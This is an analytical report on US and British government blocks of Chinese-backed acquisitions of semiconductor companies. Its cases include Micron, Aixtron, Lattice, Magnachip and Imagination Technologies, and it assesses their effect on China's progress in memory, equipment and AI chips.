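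None of these routes required takeover approval. The patents were for sale because Qimonda had failed, and the engineers could change jobs, though in some cases perhaps illegally.

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its share of global sales rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later, when Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 29 percent and Micron 21 percent, according to the Korean article *CXMT takes 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter* (Park, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

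A worldwide memory shortage explains much of this. Park reports that DRAM makers' total output grew by only about 4 percent in the quarter while prices soared. Wang and colleagues estimate that a unit of CXMT's standard DDR5 memory costs over 30 percent more to make than its rivals' and that the company would earn far less at normal prices.

China almost certainly advanced more slowly in DRAM than it would have if Unigroup had bought Micron. Unigroup would have owned one of the three big producers by about 2016, whereas CXMT did not make a profit until 2025 and still sells less than half as much as Micron. The delay in flash was shorter, perhaps six or seven years before YMTC's chips matched the leaders'.

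Even if Unigroup had bought Micron, it could not have moved all of the company's technology to Wuhan at will, because American export controls cover know-how as well as equipment. Washington could also have tightened those controls. The main effect of the bid's failure was that China put money into domestic factories instead. This took longer, but it left China with two memory companies that no foreign government can order it to sell.

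### Lumileds and Aixtron

The next two cases both involved gallium nitride, a material that produces blue light when a current passes through it and can handle high power at high frequency. This makes it useful for LED lamps and military radar.

Lumileds, in California, was the LED-making division of the Dutch group Philips. GO Scale Capital, a fund sponsored by the Chinese firm GSR Ventures and the American firm Oak Investment Partners, led a consortium that agreed to buy 80.1 percent of it. The two sides gave up in January 2016. Philips (2016) said only that they had been unable to resolve CFIUS's "unforeseen concerns". Semiconductor Today (2016) pointed out that GSR had already invested in Lattice Power, one of the few companies making gallium nitride LEDs on silicon, a different base from the usual sapphire or silicon carbide. (Lattice Power is Chinese and has no connection with the American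 company Lattice Semiconductor.)

The Chinese side already had its own gallium nitride LED business, and Lumileds would have added to it. After the deal was blocked, Philips sold the stake to Apollo, an American investment firm. There is too little public information to tell whether the block kept anything important out of China.

The German company Aixtron makes machines that pass gases over a heated wafer, where the gases react and leave a very thin crystal film. Manufacturers need such films for LEDs, lasers, solar cells, satellite communications and radar. Northrop Grumman, a large American defence contractor, was one of Aixtron's customers, according to Bloomberg's *Obama Impedes Chinese Takeover of Aixtron on Security Risk* (2016).

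In May 2016 Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, offered €670 million for the German company Aixtron. Some of the fund's owners had ties to the Chinese government. Germany approved the deal and then withdrew its approval in October, reportedly at American request. On 2 December President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business, and the whole offer lapsed a few days later because it depended on American approval. Tech Wire Asia's *China’s Fujian drops Aixtron bid after Obama blocks deal* reported that Aixtron's technology was being used to upgrade Patriot missile defence systems. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless.

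The Treasury's objection covered all of Aixtron's knowledge, including what its American staff had contributed. Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2016) noted that the order also covered assets outside the United States if the company used them in American commerce. A small American subsidiary was thus enough for the United States to stop the takeover of a German company.

By then, however, China was already learning to make such machines. Gerald Yin founded the Shanghai company Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) in 2004 after a long career at American toolmakers, including Applied Materials. AMEC mainly makes machines for etching, the step that cuts patterns into a wafer, but it had been developing deposition machines for LEDs for years before the Aixtron bid. By the end of 2018 it was selling more of the machines that make blue LEDs than either Aixtron or its American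 rival Veeco. AMEC's chief advantages were experienced engineers, state support and Chinese LED factories willing to try a local supplier, none of which depended on buying Aixtron.

ITIF ranks AMEC second among Chinese toolmakers, after Naura, which suggests that AMEC has moved far beyond LEDs. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that local firms now supply 40 percent of the Chinese market for etching and film-deposition tools. That category is much broader than Aixtron's machines, so the estimate doesn't show that China has matched Aixtron in the most demanding films.

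The block therefore didn't hold China back in LED machines for long. The case is different for machines that make gallium nitride radar and power chips, because owning Aixtron would have given a Chinese company its recipes, its test results and some knowledge of what Western defence suppliers were ordering. A Chinese company couldn't learn about those orders by hiring engineers. Company sales don't show whether China's military has since caught up in gallium nitride films.

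Aixtron's prospects looked poor when the deal collapsed. Its shares fell to €3.78, compared with the €6 offered. Management had warned that the company would have to cut costs and jobs to survive alone in a crowded market where, according to Reuters, Chinese companies "call the shots". Its chief executive asked the German government for an investment programme.

Aixtron then largely left the low-margin LED business to Chinese companies and concentrated on machines for lasers and power electronics. It recovered by selling to growing markets such as fast chargers, electric cars and data centre optics, and its revenue rose from €197 million in 2016 to €633 million in 2024. A Chinese owner might have chosen the same markets but would probably have wanted some of the machines built in China.

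### Lattice

Lattice Semiconductor, in Oregon, designs field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Hwang puts its 2016 share of the FPGA market at 3 percent, compared with 53 percent for Xilinx, 36 percent for Altera and 7 percent for Microsemi. Lattice had no factories, so a buyer would have acquired its designs, the software customers use to program the chips, and the people who maintain both.

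Canyon Bridge, a private equity fund, offered $1.3 billion for Lattice Semiconductor. One of the fund's backers was China Venture Capital Fund Corporation, which belongs to Chinese state-owned entities, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* (2017). Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2017) recounts that Lattice promised to use the investment to increase its American workforce from 350 to 700, which its chief executive described as growing American jobs "with someone else's money". Lattice Semiconductor (2017) said that CFIUS sent the case to the president because it couldn't agree on mitigation with the parties. The president prohibited the purchase on 13 September 2017.

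In a list reproduced by the law firm Akin Gump, the White House cited the possible transfer of intellectual property to the buyer, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the integrity of the chip supply chain, and the American government's own use of Lattice products. The first concern is about China catching up in chip technology, but the last two would apply even if China already had better FPGAs than Lattice's.

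Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies instead, but Imagination's graphics designs were no substitute for Lattice's. Chinese FPGA designers such as Anlogic and Gowin have since sold their own chips in the small, low-power range where Lattice specialises. Lattice's designs would presumably have helped them, or a new Chinese competitor, do so sooner. The block at most delayed China's ability to make these chips, and the delay is hard to estimate because Chinese FPGA makers had started before the bid and received state support throughout.

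Lattice did much better alone than its shareholders could have expected. Canyon Bridge had offered $8.30 a share, and by the end of 2023 the price was about $69. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2017 to $737 million in 2023, then fell to $509 million in 2024 as customers used up their inventories. Shareholders who kept their shares did better than they would have from the sale, which Lattice's management had called the best outcome for shareholders, customers and employees.

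### Magnachip

Magnachip's case shows how a target can suffer after a block. The company was listed in New York and incorporated in Delaware but operated mainly in South Korea, where it made chips that drive phone and television screens and chips that control power. In March 2021, Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, agreed to buy it for $1.4 billion, or $29 a share, a 54 percent premium, according to Pandaily's *Chinese Fund Terminates $1.4 Billion Takeover of Chip Maker Magnachip*.

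Wise Road and Magnachip had not planned to file with CFIUS. The committee insisted, as eeNews Embedded's *Wise Road withdraws after US blocks Magnachip bid* reports, and in June 2021 it put the deal on hold. In August the Treasury told Magnachip that the purchase posed risks to national security and that CFIUS had not identified any conditions, including those the companies had proposed, that would adequately reduce them, according to Winston & Strawn's *CFIUS Blocks Magnachip Semiconductor Deal* (2021). The companies refiled in September but abandoned the merger in December (Magnachip, 2021). Clifford Chance's *Back to the Future* concluded that companies should not underestimate how far the committee's authority extends. The government never published a detailed account of the risks, so outsiders can't tell whether it was worried about supply, technology or something else.

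Wise Road paid Magnachip a termination fee of $70.2 million, of which $19.2 million was deferred, Caixin's *Wise Road Drops $1.4 Billion Buyout of Magnachip* (2021) reported. A rival group based in London had offered about $1.66 billion in June, while the Chinese deal was pending, but did not buy the company. After the Chinese deal ended, Magnachip's shares traded at $16.81, according to Asia Financial's *US Chipmaker Magnachip, China’s Wise Road End $1.4bn Merger*. That was a little over half of what Wise Road had agreed to pay per share.

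Magnachip's revenue dropped from $474 million in 2021 to $232 million in 2024, and in 2025 it closed its display business to concentrate on power chips. Wise Road's failed takeover didn't cause all of this, because demand for screens also fell after the pandemic and the company lost ground to competitors. But Wise Road's money might have kept the display business alive, perhaps by moving its production nearer to China's screen makers.

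If the aim was to keep Magnachip's display technology away from China, the block worked to the extent that Wise Road did not get it, but the technology didn't do well anywhere else. Engineers look for new employers when a business closes, and shrinking companies are among the best places to recruit, as CXMT found with Qimonda. Nobody has published an account of where Magnachip's display engineers went.

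### Emcore's chip business

The most recent case is by far the smallest. Emcore, an American company that makes navigation systems for aircraft and weapons, wanted to sell its business making indium phosphide chips, which produce and detect the laser light that carries data through optical fibres. In April 2024 the managers bought the business through a new California company, HieFo, for $2.9 million, according to Duffy, Slack and colleagues in *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*. Emcore described the business as "non-core" and discontinued, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer*. HieFo's controlling owner was a Chinese citizen.

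HieFo and Emcore filed with CFIUS only after the sale had closed and the committee's team for unreported deals had investigated it. On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell everything it had acquired. Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026) reports the formal finding of "credible evidence" that HieFo might threaten national security. The Treasury cited the risks of access to Emcore's know-how and diversion of its indium phosphide chips away from the United States. HieFo had 180 days to comply, unless CFIUS extended the period, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026).

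The order's restrictions on know-how came late. HieFo had already owned the business for 20 months. It began as a management buyout, so the buyers were the people who understood the technology, and a forced sale can't take that knowledge from them. There is no public evidence that any of the know-how had reached a company in China. The order makes more sense as a way to secure supply, because AI data centres use large numbers of optical links and few companies make the chips for them.

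The seller also valued the business at less than the price of a house in parts of California, so there may be no American buyer willing to invest in it. A forced sale could then end in the same closure that Emcore seemed to be heading for.

### The case that doesn't depend on catching up

China now has large memory companies and LED machines, and Chinese FPGAs are on sale, so these blocks look fairly weak if judged only by whether China caught up. But the American government didn't claim that it could stop China from learning, and its stated reasons were at least as much about supply and military use.

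If Unigroup owned Micron, the United States would buy DRAM for weapons from a company whose owner answers to the Chinese government. That would be a problem in a war or a shortage, even if CXMT's chips were as good as Micron's. Buyers in 2026 are signing long-term contracts to secure memory, so whoever controls Micron decides which customers must wait for chips.

Sabotage is a related worry. Someone who controls the design of an FPGA could add a hidden weakness that the customer can't find by testing the finished chip. Radar and communications systems that use FPGAs would be attractive targets. No government has shown that a Chinese owner has done this with a company it bought, and the prospective buyers in these cases were investment funds with no record of sabotage. But a government that waits for proof before blocking a sale may not get it until a chip fails.

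Critics can reply that mitigation conditions would handle much of this, and both Lattice and Magnachip offered them. But for some risks, conditions work only if the owner is willing to keep them, and in a crisis the owner's government might order it not to. That is a fair reason to stop a state-backed buyer from acquiring a military supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a fund from buying a Korean maker of screen chips, unless CFIUS knew something about Magnachip's customers that it has never made public.

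### Chinese AI and chips in late 2026

Chinese developers are some months behind the best American ones in AI models, but much further behind in the chips that train and run those models. CSIS says that export controls have kept Chinese factories from producing chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation, while leading foreign manufacturers are at 2 nanometres.

Chinese companies are nevertheless selling a lot of AI chips at home. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic products will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 units of a processor said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Washington has since allowed sales of the stronger H200, but Beijing is encouraging companies to avoid American chips unless they need them.

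The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks work, and that at the end of 2025 the company used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, or 1 percent of the world's HBM wafers. Since December 2024 American rules have barred the three main suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, from selling advanced HBM to China, though some still arrives through third countries.

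The blocked deal most likely to have mattered is the bid for Micron, because Micron is one of the three suppliers of HBM. A Chinese-owned Micron might have given China's AI chipmakers the HBM they badly lack. But the rules that stop Micron from selling HBM to China today would presumably also apply to a Chinese-owned Micron with American factories. CXMT's trouble with HBM also has more immediate causes. Baptista's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* notes that CXMT can't buy the best lithography machines. The company is also still learning how to stack the chips without cracking them.

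The other five targets had little to do with AI processors. None of them made advanced logic chips or the lithography machines needed to produce them. China's shortfall in both is due much more to export controls than to blocked takeovers, and the controls also cover tools that nobody was trying to get by buying a company. CSIS reports that Chinese scientists have built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, using parts from older machines and help from former employees of ASML, the Dutch company that has a monopoly on the technology. If the prototype works at scale, China will have got the technology through hiring and the second-hand market.

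The timing of China's progress also suggests that export controls, rather than blocked takeovers, pushed Chinese factories to buy local equipment. If blocked takeovers had been the cause, the shift should have begun around 2017. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers held only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the export controls tightened, and adoption stayed low through 2021 despite years of subsidy. The share reached 35 percent in 2025. Chinese chipmakers had long preferred foreign tools because they were better, and switched to local suppliers when they could no longer count on getting foreign tools. Those local suppliers existed because of the roughly $150 billion of public money that CSIS says China has put into chips since 2014.

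## Imagination Technologies under Chinese ownership

Nine days after President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice, the fund agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British graphics processor designer based in Kings Langley, and Britain allowed the sale. Outsiders can only guess what a Chinese-backed owner would have done with Lattice or Micron. Imagination has had such an owner for nine years, so there is a record of what one did, although the people involved still disagree about some of it.

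### Designs for hire

Imagination designs graphics processing units (GPUs) and licenses the designs to chip companies, which build them into their own products. The customer usually pays a licence fee and then a royalty on each chip it sells. Apple used Imagination's GPUs in its phones and tablets for more than a decade. Other customers include Texas Instruments and MediaTek, which mostly uses the designs in chips for cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK chipmaker Imagination Technologies up for sale*.

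A GPU draws a picture by doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. Training and running an AI model also consists largely of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel, which is how Nvidia, originally a graphics company, came to dominate AI chips. Sir Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive of Imagination, told MPs that GPUs were not programmable many years ago but now do advanced AI work, and that only a few teams in the world can design them (Foreign Affairs Committee, *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK*, 2020).

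Imagination designed GPUs mainly for phones and cars, where they have to be small and use little power. A chip for an AI data centre also needs very fast memory, links to other chips and a large body of software. A Chinese company with Imagination's designs would still be a long way from competing with Nvidia, but it might save some of the years it takes to learn to build a GPU.

### How Canyon Bridge bought it

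In 2017 Apple announced that it would switch to its own GPU designs, and Imagination's share price collapsed. Losing Apple eventually cut the company's revenue by about half for a time. Canyon Bridge offered £1.82 a share, or about £549 million, according to AidData, a research group at William & Mary.

Canyon Bridge's three partners, two Americans and a Taiwanese lawyer, held 1 percent of the fund and had the legal right to run it. The other 99 percent belonged to Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong subsidiary of China Venture Capital Fund Corporation, the state-backed investor that had also supported the bid for Lattice. China Reform, a state investment company, was that corporation's largest shareholder, with 35 percent. Ray Bingham, one of the partners, told MPs that China Reform held the 99 percent, but Imagination later corrected him in writing. Press reports that call China Reform the owner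 therefore overstate its formal stake, though perhaps not its influence.

Imagination also owned MIPS, an American business that designed general-purpose processors. CFIUS could have reviewed a sale of MIPS to Canyon Bridge, and so soon after the Lattice bid was blocked, it would probably have objected. Imagination sold MIPS separately to Tallwood, a Californian venture capital firm, and Canyon Bridge bought the rest.

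At the time of the sale, British ministers could intervene in a merger on national security grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002, but buyers did not have to notify them. The BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology* reports that the government had fewer powers then than it has now, and that it had recently been hailing a "golden era" in relations with China. According to Datenna's *How Chinese state-backed investors avoided US investment screening to acquire Imagination Technologies*, Theresa May's government approved the sale because Canyon Bridge was licensed and regulated under American law. The fund later moved its registration to the Cayman Islands.

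Bingham said that Canyon Bridge's partners had assured Karen Bradley, the minister responsible, that Imagination would keep its headquarters and workforce in Britain and that Britain would remain the driving force behind its technology. When an MP asked him in 2020 whether he would make such promises legally binding, he said only that he could consider it.

Ministers had some warning of who was funding the purchase, because the offer documents described Yitai as a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Ron Black, who became chief executive of Imagination at the start of 2019, argues that the fund's structure should have removed any doubt. In evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), Black said that a private equity fund normally has many investors and buys many companies, so no single investor can dictate to the managers. Canyon Bridge had one main investor,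 and by Bingham's estimate Imagination made up 95 percent of its holdings. Black said that the Chinese side stopped paying the partners' management fees when it wanted something done differently.

### The attempt to change the board

For the first two years, the new owner largely did what it had promised. Bingham, Kao and Kuo, the three partners, told Parliament in 2020 that they had lent Imagination $50 million interest-free and that its headcount had stayed stable. Black negotiated a new multi-year licence with Apple, announced in January 2020.

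By then, according to Black, China Reform had already asked him to work for it directly. In 2019 its representatives invited him to a Beijing teahouse late on a Sunday night, without the Canyon Bridge partners. He told the BBC that they wanted him to move the company's knowledge "from the heads of the British engineers to the Chinese engineers" and then lay off the British engineers, and that he would make a lot of money. He said he refused. China Reform has not commented on this account, and no other witness to the meeting has spoken publicly.

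Bingham told MPs that in autumn 2019 China Reform began pressing for seats on Imagination's board, saying this would let it be more useful to the company in China. It proposed four directors, three of them from its own group. Black told the BBC they had "no understanding of semiconductors". Bingham, who knew three of them, said they had strong backgrounds in finance.

Imagination's managers objected for commercial as well as security reasons. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, thought that with those directors the company would struggle to sell its designs in the United States, and that it couldn't succeed without American customers. Black says he raised his concerns with two MPs and with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, without success. Rayfield resigned on 6 April 2020. So did Black, along with another senior executive, writing that he would not be part of a company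 "effectively controlled by the Chinese government", according to Datenna's *The Acquisition*.

The Conservative MP David Davis campaigned against the appointment of the four directors, and Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, asked Bingham to explain it. Dahad (2020) reported in the trade paper EE Times that the government's intervention halted the emergency board meeting due to appoint the four. Dowden did not need to issue a formal order. Bingham told MPs that ministers were one of several influences, including employees and legal advisers, and promised to consult Dowden's office about future directors.

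Black withdrew his resignation, and the company told staff that it was business as usual. On 10 April the directors dismissed him.

### What the tribunal found

A month later the Foreign Affairs Committee asked Black and Rayfield whether Canyon Bridge had tried to move Imagination's activities to China. Both said their contracts prevented them from answering. Bingham said none of the company's operations had moved. He added that core research was not being done in China "at this time", though he supposed it could be at some point.

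Black says he sued partly so that he could talk about what he knew. An employment tribunal ruled in his favour in December 2024. Lennox (2024) reported in *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* that the company had sacked him after he warned of the risks of moving its headquarters to China in return for investment. Flaherty reports in *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports* that Black had also raised concerns about Peter Kuo, one of the Canyon Bridge partners on the board.

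The Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons* (2026), which explains the award, repeats the tribunal's finding that Black's whistleblowing was the main reason for his dismissal. Kuo had wanted to remove him for some time. Bingham had been willing to keep him, but joined the other two directors to keep the board united and "also due to pressure from China Reform". This is hard to reconcile with Bingham's evidence to MPs in 2020 that withdrawing the four nominees proved the partners were in charge. On the tribunal's account, China Reform influenced who ran the company a few days after that withdrawal.

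The ruling only partly vindicates Black. The tribunal held him 20 percent responsible for his dismissal because he had coordinated the executives' resignations and brought bad publicity on the company. It also concluded he would have left within six months anyway. The Employment Tribunals' *Remedy Judgment* (2026) awarded him $1,997,257, less than 1 percent of the $257 million he says he lost.

The tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone moved technology to China, because British law protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes that what he reports shows wrongdoing, even if he is mistaken. The tribunal issued its main judgment with redactions, and Black told MPs in May 2026 that some of the information was still not public although journalists had asked for it.

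### The Chinese licensees

The best evidence of a transfer is that three Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon, licensed Imagination's technology. Moore Threads and Biren make GPUs for AI, among other uses. In *Imagination's GPU Adds DirectX 11*, Byrne names Innosilicon and Moore Threads as customers for BXT, a design for PCs and cloud gaming servers that was much larger than Imagination's phone GPUs. The United States put Moore Threads and Biren on its Entity List in 2023.

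An ordinary GPU licence gives the customer a finished design to put into a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* reports that all three companies could go further and use Imagination's instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands and that programmers write software for. This kind of licence, called an architectural licence, lets a company design its own processors around the instruction set and change them as it likes.

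Some licences also included training. Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China's backdoor to AI tech?* describes a plan from about 2021 to train licensees step by step in GPU design over two years. The underlying research is by UK-China Transparency, a British charity that drew on whistleblowers. Two of them said the "knowledge transfer programmes" in the licences were broad enough for specialists at Moore Threads and Biren to reproduce almost all of the technology, according to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*.

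Black had described in 2020, without referring to Imagination, how a licence can turn into a transfer. The customer first buys the right to use a design, then pays for help with the source code under a separate agreement. Next it buys training, because its engineers don't understand the code well enough. Finally it hires some of the engineers who wrote the code. Each step is an ordinary commercial deal or change of job, and at the end the customer can improve the design without the seller's help.

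Bingham told the same MPs that many companies, some of them Chinese, had tried to copy what Imagination does from its licences and had mostly failed. That may well be true of a customer with only the finished design, but training in how the design works is meant to give the customer what it can't get by copying.

Imagination denies wrongdoing. It says that architectural licences are normal in its industry, that the Chinese state did not direct it to transfer technology, that it has always complied with export and trade laws, and that its technology is not used in military products. Canyon Bridge told the BBC that it alone had found and led the purchase of Imagination.

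Most press accounts of the licences rely on UK-China Transparency's report, so there is little independent confirmation. Black also relied on it when he told MPs that others had carried out the transfer he had refused to make. It is fairly well established that Moore Threads and Biren had licences, but much less clear how much of their chips comes from Imagination, partly because Moore Threads' founder had previously run Nvidia's business in China and could recruit engineers who already knew how to build GPUs.

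### Whether ownership made the difference

Moore Threads and Biren got Imagination's designs without owning the company, by buying licences that any owner could lawfully have sold them, subject to export controls. A British or American owner might have sold them too, because Imagination had lost its biggest customer and was making losses, while the Chinese electronics market was growing quickly. Licensing designs around the world was the whole business even under Yassaie, who was relaxed about foreign investment as long as development stayed in Britain.

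An independent Imagination would have had a good reason not to teach its customers to do without it, since it would lose their future fees and gain new competitors. It might still have agreed if the price were high enough or if it were desperate for cash. An owner funded by the Chinese state has less reason to object, because the state gains if Moore Threads succeeds, even if Imagination's sales suffer. So ownership probably had the most effect on how much teaching came with the licences, and on what terms. The prices would help to show whether the deals made commercial sense for Imagination, but they are not public.

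The company's accounts provide only limited evidence. *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* (Ingham, 2026) reports that China provided roughly 18 percent of the company's revenue, which comes to about $12 million on 2025 sales. This is a small return for a company said to have handed over its most valuable knowledge. But most of the fees for licences and training would have come in earlier years, and low revenue from China could also mean that the licensees no longer need much from Imagination.

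The government's intervention in 2020 kept the four nominees off the board, but the owner stayed the same, and the chief executive who had refused to move the knowledge to China was gone within a week. The training plan dates from about a year later. The timing suggests that controlling who sat on the board still left the company able to transfer technology through sales.

Blocking the purchase in 2017 would have removed the pressure from China Reform, but Imagination could still have licensed its technology to Chinese companies. To stop that, Britain would have had to control exports of GPU designs and the related training. Bingham said in 2020 that, with one very small exception, Imagination's licences had not needed export approval because they were for consumer products. A fund-owned company in trouble might also have closed, or sold its engineers' work in parts, as Qimonda's administrators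 did with its patents. The same knowledge could therefore have reached China even if Britain had blocked the purchase.

### The company in late 2026

Canyon Bridge still owns Imagination. It put the company up for sale but then called off the sale, citing poor market conditions, and Imagination says no sale is "currently under active consideration". Revenue fell 39.7 percent to $65.1 million in 2025, mainly because a long-standing customer, probably Apple, ended its contract. Telecompaper's *Imagination Technologies revenue hit by end of long-term contract* shows that the whole fall came from licensing, while royalties rose slightly.

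The drop left Imagination without enough cash to meet the conditions of a $100 million loan it took from the American investment firm Fortress in 2024. Canyon Bridge has put in another $37 million this year. The company says that trading has improved strongly since then and that it has signed a long-term deal that should transform its position in consumer devices. Its new chief executive, Mosen, built up WeEn Semiconductors and held senior posts in Asia at NXP and Infineon. Jon Peddie Research's *A new CEO, a cleared deck* considers his experience in China essential because Imagination is so exposed to that market.

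The government has announced no order against Imagination or its owner. The NSI Act lets it call in past deals, but only those that closed from November 2020 onwards, and this one closed in 2017. In May 2026 the Business and Trade Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked how a buyer that CFIUS had stopped was able to buy a British company. Black said he didn't know, but that the Americans had clearly reached a different conclusion. Earlier in the hearing he had called Britain's new rules quite good, but said that, judging by Imagination, hardly anyone followed up on them. A future buyer would almost certainly have to notify the government, because designs for computer processors fall within the Act's mandatory sectors. Ministers could then review Imagination's ownership, as they chose not to do in 2017, but its Chinese customers have already received their training.

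## British orders against Chinese buyers of chip technology

Moore Threads and Biren got Imagination's designs through licences, which ordinary merger law does not cover. The NSI Act does cover licences, and the first deal that ministers prohibited under it was a university's licence to a company in Beijing. By the end of 2024, ministers had also acted against Chinese-backed buyers of a software firm, a factory and a chip designer. Of these four cases, only the one involving the chip designer reached a court judgment.

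| Date of order | Technology | Buyer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | University of Manchester's vision sensors | Beijing Infinite Vision Technology | Licence prohibited |
| August 2022 | Pulsic's chip-design software | Super Orange, Hong Kong | Purchase prohibited |
| November 2022 | Newport Wafer Fab's power chip factory | Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent | Sale of at least 86% |
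| November 2024 | FTDI's USB chips | FTDI Holding, which belongs to Chinese funds | Sale of the whole 80.2% stake |

### A licence and a software firm

The Manchester technology consists of two vision chips, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, which do some image processing inside the sensor. This saves time and power compared with an ordinary camera, which sends every frame to a separate processor. Taylor Wessing (2022) thought the technology could lead to a new generation of autonomous robots. The licence would have let the Beijing company develop, manufacture and sell products based on the chips. Ministers objected that the technology had civilian and military uses and that the buyer could use it to build "defence or technological capabilities", according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022).

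The university didn't have to notify anyone, because the compulsory rules apply to purchases of companies and this was a purchase of an asset (Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act*). In January 2023 the government adjusted the order to clarify what the university had to do about its own employees, and to let it share the technology in some circumstances if a minister agreed (UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023)). The change suggests that the original terms fit poorly with academic work, which depends on researchers talking to people elsewhere.

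Pulsic makes chip design software, which turns a circuit diagram into the exact shapes that a factory prints on the wafer. A few American companies dominate this market. Super Orange, a Hong Kong-based firm, tried to buy Pulsic. Super Orange's controlling owner had received money from the "Big Fund", the Chinese state's chip investment fund, according to Caixin Global's *UniVista* page. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, barred the purchase as "necessary and proportionate to mitigate the risk to national security", according to RTHK's *UK blocks takeover by Hong Kong-based firm* (2022). A Chinese owner would have gained working code and the people who maintain it, in a field where China depends heavily on American suppliers.

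In both cases the government acted before the buyer took over, so the technology stayed with its owner. The official notices cover only the deals, so they don't show whether the technology has since been of much use to Britain, including whether Manchester has found another licensee or how Pulsic's business has done.

### Newport Wafer Fab

The Newport case is harder because the buyer had already been running the factory for more than a year. According to Tech Monitor, the South Wales plant dates from 1982 and makes power chips, mostly for carmakers. It is Britain's largest chip factory and can process more than 30,000 wafers a month.

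Nexperia, which grew out of the Dutch group Philips, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition* (2022), Nexperia bought 14 percent of Newport Wafer Fab in March 2021 and appointed two directors to its board. It bought the rest in July 2021. Nexperia (2022) says it rescued a company that was starved of investment and close to collapse, repaid the company's taxpayer loans, and agreed to spend more than £80 million on new equipment. It also says the Welsh Government welcomed the deal.

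The British government at first let Nexperia's purchase of Newport stand. Nexperia says the business department and the National Security Adviser each looked at the deal and found no substantive reason to block it. The NSI Act, which came into force on 4 January 2022, gave ministers six months to call in older deals they already knew about. On 25 May, less than six weeks before that deadline, Nexperia learned from the press that ministers had called in the Newport deal.

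On 16 November 2022 the new business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the plant. The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) lists two risks, one from work the plant might do in future and one from its location. Neither concerned the car chips Newport was making. The first was that Nexperia might bring back work on compound semiconductors, which could undermine British capabilities. These are chip materials made of two or more elements, such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride, and they cope with higher voltages or frequencies than plain silicon. The second risk arose because South Wales has a cluster of companies that specialise in these materials. The government thought Nexperia might gain access to their expertise, and that its presence might keep the cluster out of future national security projects.

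Nexperia had offered not to do any compound semiconductor work in Newport, and to give the government direct control and a part in managing the site. It complained that ministers never discussed these proposals or visited the factory. The offer would have dealt fairly well with the risk from compound semiconductor work, since a new production line is difficult to hide. The plant would still have been close to its neighbours, though a defence customer might have accepted a plant that the government helped to run.

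Nexperia promised to appeal, and said the order put more than 500 jobs and over £100 million of taxpayers' money at risk. There is no published judgment. A year after the order, Nexperia agreed to sell the plant to Vishay, an American maker of electronic components. The sale closed on 6 March 2024 for about $177 million in cash, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vishay completes acquisition of Nexperia's Newport Wafer Fab following UK Government approval* (2024). The UK government also lists a 2024 final order on the purchase of Neptune 6, the plant's holding company, by Vishay's subsidiary Siliconix, so the American owner evidently had to accept conditions too.

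In November 2024 Vishay announced a £51 million investment, to which the Welsh Government (2024) contributed £5 million. DatacenterDynamics described this as the first phase of a planned £1 billion programme that would add more than 400 jobs by 2030. In March 2025 Vishay announced a £250 million plan to make silicon carbide chips for electric cars, with support from a British fund for the car industry.

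In the UK government's *Hundreds of millions of pounds to turbocharge manufacturing sector in Wales*, ministers said the £250 million would "directly support over 500" skilled jobs, but most of those jobs were existing ones. The plant already had 480 employees, and the investment was due to add 110, according to eeNews Europe's *UK confirms £250m Vishay Newport fab investment*. Nexperia had put the workforce at more than 500 in 2022, so employment at Newport had fallen slightly by early 2025.

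Newport's existing capability therefore stayed in Britain under another foreign owner, Vishay. If Vishay carries out its plans, the plant will also start working with silicon carbide, a compound semiconductor, which is the kind of work Britain feared Nexperia would start there. This makes sense if Britain's concern was always about who would learn from that work.

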